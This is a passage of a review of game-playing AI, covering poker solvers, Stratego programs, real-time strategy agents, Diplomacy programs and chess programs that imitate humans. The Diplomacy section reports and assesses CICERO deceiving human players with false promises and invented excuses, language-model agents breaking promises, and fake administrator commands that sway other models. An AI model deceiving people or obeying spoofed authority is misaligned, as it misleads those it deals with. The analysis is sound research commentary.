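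Against a player who always calls, bluffing has a weighted value of −1 and checking −0.5. Ann's regret is now 0 for bluffing and +0.5 for checking, and her totals are 0.125 and 0.375. In the third round she therefore bluffs with probability 0.125 / 0.5 = 1/4, close to the equilibrium probability of 1/3. Later rounds will overshoot again in both directions, but her average strategy converges. Fan and Farina (2026) note in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have proved this for two-player zero-sum games. There is no such guarantee for three or more players.

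### The poker programs

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share up to five more, and there are four rounds of betting. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets, and researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). In the two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

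Cepheus, which Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta announced in 2015, nearly solved two-player limit hold'em. The group ran a faster version of CFR on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. The resulting strategy has an exploitability of just under 1 mbb. That figure is a calculated bound against every possible opponent, so Cepheus did not need a match to establish its strength. A person who knew the perfect counter-strategy and played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years still could not be 95% confident of being ahead.

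No-limit hold'em is far too large for that calculation, and researchers tested their programs against professionals instead.

| Program and date | Format | Opponents | Hands | Program's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | two players | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 mbb |
| Libratus, January 2017 | two players | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 147 mbb |
| Pluribus, 2019 | one copy against five professionals | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 48 mbb |
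| Pluribus, 2019 | five copies against one professional | 2 professionals, 5,000 hands each | 10,000 | 32 mbb |

DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was stronger than Libratus. Few of its opponents specialised in the two-player game, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands the organisers had asked for. Only the top three won prizes, which gave players who were behind a reason to gamble. Libratus faced four of the best specialists, who shared $200,000 according to their results. The organisers also dealt each hand twice with the cards swapped, so that when Libratus got lucky cards against one player, another player got the same cards against Libratus. The Pluribus figures are already statistically corrected for luck, but the 48 mbb result has a standard error of 25, so it is much weaker evidence than the Libratus result.

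Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that at the end of each day the team gave the program's professional opponents a log of every hand it had held. Poker players seldom get such help, but the professionals still lost. Brown also says Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. The three-card game suggests why such overbets can work. If Ann could bet 20 chips instead of one, Ben should call only one bet in eleven, she could bluff with ten queens out of eleven, and her average profit would rise from 0.33 to 0.91 chips. In real poker, players also hold middling hands, which do badly when only opponents with very strong hands call, so large bets suit only some situations.

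### Subgame solving and why its cost grows

Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, treating similar hands and bet sizes as identical. During play, it computed a more precise strategy for the rest of the hand. This method, called subgame solving, is the counterpart of search in chess.

A chess program can choose a move without knowing how the position arose, but a poker program that ignores how the hand has been played can be exploited. Suppose Ben waits until Ann has bet, then solves the rest of the hand on the assumption that one bet in four is a bluff. Calling and folding each lose him one chip on average, so his program could correctly calculate that always folding is as good as any other strategy. But if he always folds, Ann can win the pot by bluffing with every queen.

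Safe subgame solving prevents this by accounting for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game. In the original equilibrium, Ann's queen is worth −1 and her ace 5/3, and Ben's program looks for a strategy that gives neither card more than its original value. Ben must call at least two-thirds of the time to hold the queen to −1, and at most two-thirds of the time to hold the ace to 5/3. The solver therefore recovers the right answer, which is to call exactly two-thirds of the time, but it can do so only by considering cards that Ann may not have.

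DeepStack combined subgame solving with a neural network so that it could stop searching before the end of the hand. The network's input included the pot, the shared cards and the probability of every private hand for both players, and it output a value for each of those hands. The probabilities provide information about the players' strategies that is missing from the shared cards.

A hold'em player can be dealt any of 1,326 hands. Ben's program has to consider every hand Ann might have, and for each one, every hand Ann might think Ben has, and so on. The resulting positions make up the common-knowledge set, the smallest set of positions that both players know must include the real one. In two-player hold'em, this set has at most 1,326 × 1,225 positions, or about 1.6 million, which fits in a computer's memory. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge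 for imperfect-information games*, calculate that the set can reach 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess, where each player sees only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can move to. In Stratego, each player has more than 10³³ ways to set up the pieces.

### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, plays Fog of War chess without listing the common-knowledge set. It keeps a list of the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred before each move. It combines these with calculations saved from its previous move, and discards any position that it can infer the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled out. Until time runs out, it then alternates between finding an approximate equilibrium of the current tree with a version of CFR and extending the tree along lines that at least one player would choose. It uses Stockfish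 to estimate the value of the new positions.

Discarding positions in this way is risky because some of them could affect the right move. Stockfish's estimates also assume that both players can see the whole board. Still, Obscuro beat the previous best program by 834 wins to 133, with 33 draws. Zhang and Sandholm also tested it in more than 120 games against people, including the top-ranked player, and concluded that it was stronger than any of them. Obscuro randomises less than theory would suggest, choosing among at most three moves and often playing only the most likely one. Their tests showed that this restriction helped considerably.

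### DeepNash: Stratego without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where enemy pieces are but learn their identities only in battle, when one piece moves onto another. The lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepMind's DeepNash, which does no search and so avoids the computation that subgame solving requires.

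In such games, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as each copy learns to beat the other's latest one. DeepNash damps the cycle by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, and it periodically replaces the reference. Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. Starting from a reference of 99.9% heads for both players, the penalised game settles at 89.6% for one and 26.3% for the other. Those numbers become the next reference, and repeating the process leads to the equilibrium.

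DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), described the game as mastered.

That was premature. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents there did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

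### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, built by Sokota and colleagues at four American universities, combines self-play with search. One network chooses the starting arrangement, and another chooses moves and predicts results. Both start from random play and learn without human games. Training penalises strategies that become too predictable. The penalty is strong at first, when the networks change quickly, and weakens as the changes become smaller. When the team weakened the penalty too slowly, the program did not reach its full strength. When they weakened it too fast, play improved rapidly for a while, then lost its variety, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

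Ataraxos's third network, the belief network, learns from self-play games to guess what each of the opponent's hidden pieces is. The training program has access to the correct answers in these games. The network guesses one piece at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account.

1. The belief network generates a sample of complete boards that fit what the player has seen.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from those boards, with the move network choosing for both sides. In its main match it used 1,000 such continuations, each up to 40 half-moves long.
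3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions to give each candidate a value.
4. It adjusts the move probabilities towards the better candidates and picks a move at random from the new probabilities.

The adjustment in the last step maximises

average value − 0.02 × D(new, network) − 0.002 × D(new, random)

where D measures how far the new probabilities are from the move network's and from a random player's. If two moves start with equal probabilities and the search rates one of them 0.02 higher, its probability rises to about 71%, not 100%. This restraint is essential. The full program had an Elo rating of 2,218, compared with 2,095 for the move network alone, but without the first penalty it dropped to 1,733. The continuations assume an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, and without the penalty the search relied on peculiarities of its own play that other opponents do not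 share.

Replacing the trained belief network with guesses based on random play gave a rating of 2,148, so even crude guesses made the search useful. The whole search added only 123 points, much less than search adds to networks for chess and Go. Sokota and colleagues caution that Elo suits Stratego poorly, because randomised play can narrow the margins between players. They also note that their search cannot improve indefinitely with more computation, because it imitates a single step of training.

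In July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent over 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The match lasted three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. The team paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. These conditions make the result more convincing than DeepNash's, since Niemeijer had time, information and a reason to look for a weakness. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against a wider range of players. The study appeared in *Nature* on 1 October 2026.

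| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during play | no | yes |
| Self-play games in training | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Record at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The estimate of DeepNash's training cost relies partly on a DeepMind researcher's memory of how long training took. Even with a large error in that figure, DeepNash would have cost several hundred times as much as Ataraxos. Part of the difference comes from Ataraxos's fast simulator, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games. The two programs have never played each other. When Sokota's team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

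With new training, the method also worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, the network without search beat three of the top four players in 50-game series, including Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, although he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent. The team also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. In poker, Fan and Farina used self-play to train a two-player no-limit program that does not search. It won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands against Slumbot, a strong CFR-based program. That lead is modest, and they did not test the program against professionals.

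### StarCraft and Dota

Real-time strategy games add simultaneous moves and time pressure to hidden information. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, in which players gather resources and command armies. It began by imitating human games. DeepMind then trained a population of programs, called a league, to avoid cycling through the same strategies. The main programs tried to beat all the others, while programs called exploiters only looked for weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole.

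In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. Players objected to the conditions. The matches used one map and one of the three playable races, and the program could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move the camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than a professional, but in battles it produced short bursts of precise commands that no human could match. A version that had to move the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. Later that year, DeepMind trained a new version to play all three races, made it use the camera and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players online. This was a fairer test, but it did not show that the program could beat the best professionals.

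OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It had trained for ten months, mostly against its current version and partly against older ones, with extra hand-written rewards for intermediate goals. After the match, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. But it played a reduced version of Dota, in which teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and it received the state of the game as data instead of reading a screen. How much of the victory came from better strategy and how much from faster coordination remains in dispute.

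### Generals.io

Generals.io is a much simpler real-time game. Two players usually compete on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares. Each builds an army and tries to find and capture the other's base, seeing no farther than the squares next to their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested whether a program could learn to play at the top level without a league, human games, hand-written rewards or search. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against the current version of itself and learning only from wins and losses.

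Random players rarely capture a distant base, so training began with the two bases close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. For its public games, the team used a running average of the network's recent weights instead of the latest ones. From 4,000 training steps onwards, the averaged network was stronger by an average of 65 Elo points. The researchers suggest that it can still handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets in training.

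The agent has no separate belief network, but one of its components appears to track the hidden base. After first contact with the enemy but before the agent had seen the base, this component focused on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. Straka and colleagues did not establish whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

During two months on the public ladder, the agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the best human player 189–67 and the second best 32–18. The complaint about bursts of speed applies less here because the game allows each player only one action per half-second turn, though a person may still struggle to choose well at that pace. The site published every game and the agent did not change during the two months, so opponents could study it.

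## Negotiation in Diplomacy, from CICERO to language-model agents

Self-play was enough to train top-level Stratego programs without any human games, but it has not been enough for Diplomacy. A Diplomacy player can rarely win without help from the others, so a program playing with people has to cooperate in ways they recognise.

### Rules that force players to cooperate

Seven players each command a European power from the years before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and gains or loses units as its number of centres changes. A player who controls 18 centres wins, but experienced players often join forces to prevent this and then agree to a draw.

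In each turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs. They then write an order for every unit and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water or support another unit, even another player's. All units are equally strong, so a single attacker cannot dislodge a single defender. For example, a French army in Burgundy can dislodge a German army in Munich only if another unit, such as an Italian army in Tyrolia, supports the attack and nobody supports the defender. France therefore needs a promise from Italy, but nothing enforces it. Italy may have told Germany the opposite, and France won't find out until the players reveal their orders.

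In the no-press version of the game, players cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves. Supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger, for example, can be an offer of friendship.

### Why self-play can learn the wrong conventions

An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be safe against any opponent only in two-player zero-sum games. When players can gain by cooperating, many ways of cooperating may work, and self-play may settle on one that people do not use.

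In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split $100, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In self-play, the second player learns to accept even $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and the first player learns to offer no more than that. People, however, often reject offers they consider unfair. Suppose they accept $1 one time in ten and $40 nine times in ten. A program trained by self-play would then earn an average of $9.90 by offering $1, when it could earn $54 by offering $40. More self-play would not correct the mistake, because the program's copies never reject a low offer.

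The program has found an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. If the second player refuses anything below $40, the first player's best choice is to offer $40, and that is an equilibrium too. A program cannot determine from the rules which of these equilibria people will expect.

The same problem appeared in no-press Diplomacy. DORA, a program that Meta trained by self-play from random settings, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. Starting from an imitation of human play did not solve the problem, because the program still drifted away from human play as self-play continued (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

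### How piKL keeps a program close to human play

Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced a method called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). It rewards moves with a high expected value and penalises departures from a model of human play. Each player's policy π maximises

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

where u(π) is the expected result against the other players' current policies and τ is the anchor policy, a network trained to predict human moves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the method the last two letters of its name:

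D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the program often plays moves that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy that maximises the whole expression gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of the move. Suppose people choose a safe set of orders 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the expected scores are 0.20 and 0.25.

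| λ | Probability of the bold orders |
|---|---|
| very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

The program imitates people when λ is large and plays the highest-value move when λ is small. A move's value depends on what the other players do, so piKL calculates a policy for every player, recalculates the values against those policies, and repeats both steps, averaging the results.

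In no-press Diplomacy, one setting of piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and won 1.4 times as often against the best earlier programs. With the same penalty, chess and Go programs won more than 85% of games against the imitation networks that guided them.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used an extension of piKL to train Diplodocus, a no-press program. People differ in how closely they follow common practice, so Diplodocus draws λ at random from a range when it predicts other players' orders. During play the range runs from 0.0001 to 0.1, and after the first turn Diplodocus uses the lowest value to choose its own orders. It therefore predicts somewhat conventional play from others while playing close to the best response itself.

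The program also has to narrow the options. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has about 10¹⁴ possible combinations. Diplodocus considers up to 30 likely combinations for each player, looks one turn ahead and evaluates the resulting positions with a value network. That network learned from self-play that used the same penalty and a fixed anchor policy.

Meta tested two versions, trained with different penalty strengths, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. If nobody won outright, each player's score was the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. A player with 10 centres against three opponents with 8 each, for example, scored 100/292, or 34%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

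| Player | Rank among 43 by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games. BRBot had trained only against imitations of human players. The results clearly separate Diplodocus from DORA, but the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot or the best people. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. Bakhtin and colleagues say Diplodocus played at least at expert level in this group. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all preferred a version of it as an ally.

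Diplodocus still played in ways that surprised experts. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's next Diplomacy program. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war, then repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. Zijlstra took this support as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately made a crippling attack. The anchor policy kept Diplodocus's play familiar enough for a person to interpret but did not make it a reliable ally.

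### One turn of CICERO

Later in 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, which plays the full game and negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combines piKL with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The language model learned first from general internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games.

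1. An imitation network estimates each player's likely orders from the board and from that player's conversation with CICERO. These estimates become the anchor policy for piKL, which raises the probability of orders that would benefit the player.
2. Other players may coordinate in conversations that CICERO cannot see. The program therefore samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those that people would be likely to play together.
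3. CICERO chooses the orders with the best expected result against these combinations, with a small penalty for orders that a person in the same conversation would be unlikely to give.
4. For each message, the program forms an intent: the orders it plans to give and the orders it wants from the recipient. It picks the recipient's orders from those it considers likely, choosing the ones that would help CICERO most.
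5. The language model writes candidate messages from the intent, the board and the conversation so far. If the intent is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the message may ask Italy for that support.
6. Filters reject unsuitable messages, and CICERO sends one that passes.

The program updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits the latest version when the turn ends.

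Messages affect CICERO's plan as well as describing it. In one of Meta's examples, CICERO plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will leave the Channel, and it withdraws its own fleet. If England replies angrily, CICERO predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only on condition that France also abandon Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would expose it too much. CICERO has no separate step for detecting lies. A promise raises the estimated probability of the promised orders, but piKL can lower it if breaking the promise would benefit the player who made it.

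To train the language model to follow intents, the team had to label each human message with the orders it was about. Players' eventual orders were unreliable labels, because people lie and change their minds. The team therefore trained another network on situations in which players seemed truthful, then used it to infer the intended orders from the conversation up to each message. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the program's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the intent.

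One of CICERO's filters, a set of 16 classifiers, caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent, but discarded 24% of all messages. A third estimated how the other players would react and removed messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as one warning a neighbour of an attack.

### CICERO's league results

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, sending 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

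Meta reported that CICERO scored more than twice as much as the average human player over 40 games. This ratio makes the result sound more impressive than it is, because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so a higher score for CICERO lowers the average for the other six players. CICERO's score of 25.8% left them with an average of 12.4%. Compared with an equal share of 14.3%, CICERO scored about 1.8 times as much. This is still a strong result, but it does not show that CICERO was better than the best human players.

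The conditions may also have helped CICERO. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, so they had little time to make complicated plans or question an odd message. The website mentioned that it was involved in AI research, but nobody told the players that a program was in their game. One player said after a game that an account might be a bot, but the others did not pursue the idea. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO sometimes contradicted its own plans, and suspect that people overlooked this because they make similar mistakes when rushed.

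### The dispute over honesty and persuasion

Meta's team described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in *AI deception* (2024), a survey of AI systems that mislead people. In one example, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a German move into the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the same waters. In another, CICERO was offline for ten minutes and, when a player asked where it had been, claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

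CICERO's design explains how both descriptions could be partly true. Its messages were supposed to match the orders it planned at the time, but the plan could change as soon as the next message arrived. Its intents for later turns came from a network that imitated people, not from its own planning. Intents also covered only orders, not statements about other things, such as a telephone call.

CICERO could also mislead people by saying nothing. Zijlstra recalls that when CICERO planned to betray someone, its language model produced honest messages about the plan, the filter rejected all of them because they would hurt CICERO's position, and the player heard nothing. If CICERO still planned to work with that player on the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen their message in time. Players often accepted this excuse unless CICERO used it on them repeatedly. Zijlstra suggests that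 CICERO learned the excuse from human games, where people also use it after a silence.

The evidence therefore supports Meta's claim only in the narrow sense that CICERO's messages usually matched its current plans. Park and colleagues are right that it deceived people in the ordinary sense, but their description of some cases as premeditated is less well supported. Bakhtin and colleagues say that CICERO modeled the effect of conversation only on the current turn's orders, not how its words might affect a relationship later in the game. It could break a promise without having planned to when it made it, though the effect on the other player was the same.

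In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues used about two dozen games between people and CICERO to test whether it won by persuasion. They found that CICERO consistently outplayed people on the board but was limited as a communicator, and had particular difficulty deceiving and persuading them. Diplodocus had also averaged 26% to 27% without sending any messages. This shows that a program can score that well through moves alone, but it does not measure what conversation added for CICERO, because Diplodocus faced different people under different rules.

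### General-purpose language models as players

CICERO needed a large collection of human games and several specially trained networks. Researchers have since tested whether ordinary language models can play without either. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built an open harness, the software that shows a language model the game and carries out its moves. It describes the board in text and lists the legal orders, nearby enemies and nearest supply centres for each unit. The models exchange messages, keep a private diary and rate each rival on a scale from enemy to ally before giving orders.

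The team had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6, and the lowest-ranked model scored 29.4. The margins of error for the top models overlap. The game engine rejected roughly 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

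The prompt made a large difference to how the models played. With the original prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, which usually wastes a turn. This fell to 45.8% when the prompt asked it to put its own attacks first, and to 40.8% when the prompt told it that even failed attacks tie down defenders. It fell to 24.1% with the most aggressive prompt, which also required the model to name the centres it would capture. With that prompt, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. A low score in this harness may therefore reflect an overly cautious interpretation of the task as well as a lack of ability.

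Negotiation may not have helped every model equally. When the team removed it, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with negotiation the gap was only 0.65, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies. This is possible, but they did not report a test of whether negotiation changed the gap, and with only 20 games per model, luck could easily explain the difference.

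*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning problems, board games, the card game Hanabi and Diplomacy. OpenAI's o1 solved 59% of the planning problems, and the smaller o1-mini solved 13%. But the paper found that o1's written reasoning could become less coherent when it interacted with many other players, so its ability to plan alone did not guarantee that it would plan well while negotiating.

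The models in Duffy's harness also broke many promises. Another language model compared four models' promises with their next orders and judged that they broke between 35% and 51% of them on average. They broke two-thirds to three-quarters of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Some of these failures may be mistakes rather than betrayals, since support orders are difficult to write correctly and the models often got them wrong. The judging was also imperfect, with repeated judgments agreeing 84% of the time.

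The same models were easy to manipulate. In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over opponents controlled by Mistral-Small, all of which considered it an enemy. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, while fake administrator commands to obey Turkey improved them in 31%. A person would be unlikely to fall for such a command, so success at persuading other models is weak evidence of an ability to persuade people.

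In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models negotiate. They used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more centres that year, and discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24. The tactics may not have caused the gains, because people who write more use more of every tactic, and players with willing allies have more to write about.

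The team then asked models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to reply to messages from 1,000 points in human games. All of them gave less reassurance and expressed fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres made the models' tactics more like those of people, though gaps remained in these two areas. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

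No general-purpose model appears to have matched CICERO's results against people. Duffy's models played only against other models, and Li's wrote single replies without playing whole games. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well newer models would do in a league like CICERO's.

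## Programs that imitate human players, and how engines changed human play

CICERO stayed close to human habits because people had to cooperate with it. In chess, programmers imitate people because the best engines are too strong to be useful opponents for most players. Chess websites offer weakened versions, but many players find that these do not play like people.

### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak human

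The usual way to weaken a chess engine is to limit how far ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes its play more human. They ran Stockfish at each search depth from 1 to 15 on positions from Lichess games and checked how often each version chose the move the person had played. The versions matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version was generally the best predictor of their moves, although it plays far better than they do.

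This is probably because a shallow search checks nearly everything within its depth limit but misses whatever lies beyond it. People can overlook a threat on the next move and still find a long plan they know from other games.

Stopping an engine's training early did not make it imitate players of a particular level either. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The strongest version matched 46% of human moves, but no version matched players of one level much better than players of other levels. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

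### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games instead of self-play. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each network learned to predict the move that the person played, good or bad. Maia does no search and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

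The test used 10,000 games from each band. It left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the player's clock.

| Program | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900 | 46.0% |
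| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

Unlike the engines, each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated near those it had trained on. All the programs predicted blunders less well than good moves, but Maia predicted even blunders better than Leela did. Adding a short tree search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. No program could come close to 100% accuracy, because people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

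### Maia-2 and Allie

Maia's nine networks learned independently, so their predictions can be inconsistent. They may predict that players at one level will find the right move, that slightly better players will miss it, and that still better players will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. In 27% of a sample of positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its average accuracy in predicting players' moves was 53.25%, against 51.39% for the best of the three Maia networks in the comparison.

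Allie also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million fast games. Allie uses the moves so far to predict the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. It treats resigning as a possible move. Its predicted times correlated with people's actual times at 0.697, but were usually too short. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in only 0.1% of those where the player had continued.

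One version of Allie uses the predicted time to decide how much to search:

number of simulations = c × predicted thinking time

The team chose the constant c so that Allie averaged 50 simulations per move. If the average predicted time were five seconds, Allie would run 10 simulations for a move predicted to take one second and 200 for a move predicted to take 20 seconds.

The team tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people. A well-calibrated program should perform at its opponent's rating at every level. Each error below is the difference between the program's performance rating and its opponents' average rating within a 200-point rating group.

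| Program | Average error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network for the nearest rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

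Search made Allie a much better match for experts but slightly too strong for beginners. The time-based search improved its performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points but raised its move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A few moves can decide a game, so two programs can match human moves about equally often and still differ greatly in strength.

### Later programs

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and takes the previous seven positions as input along with the current one. Maia-3 was the most accurate program on the test set that Zhang's team assembled.

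| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network for the nearest rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model | 53.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

All the programs that beat Maia-2 on this test had access to earlier moves. Tang and colleagues had left these out of Maia-2 because they expected the effect to be small, but Monroe and colleagues found that including them helped substantially. Maia-2's lead over Maia was only 0.4 points on this test, compared with nearly two points on Maia-2's own test. Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in this test, which may explain part of the difference.

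*Otter* (2026) describes a program that predicts human moves using the clock and earlier moves as well as the current position. It predicted 55.23% of moves correctly, compared with 47.61% for a version given only the position. The full program scored two percentage points above the published figure for Maia-2, but that lead is uncertain because the two programs were not tested on the same positions.

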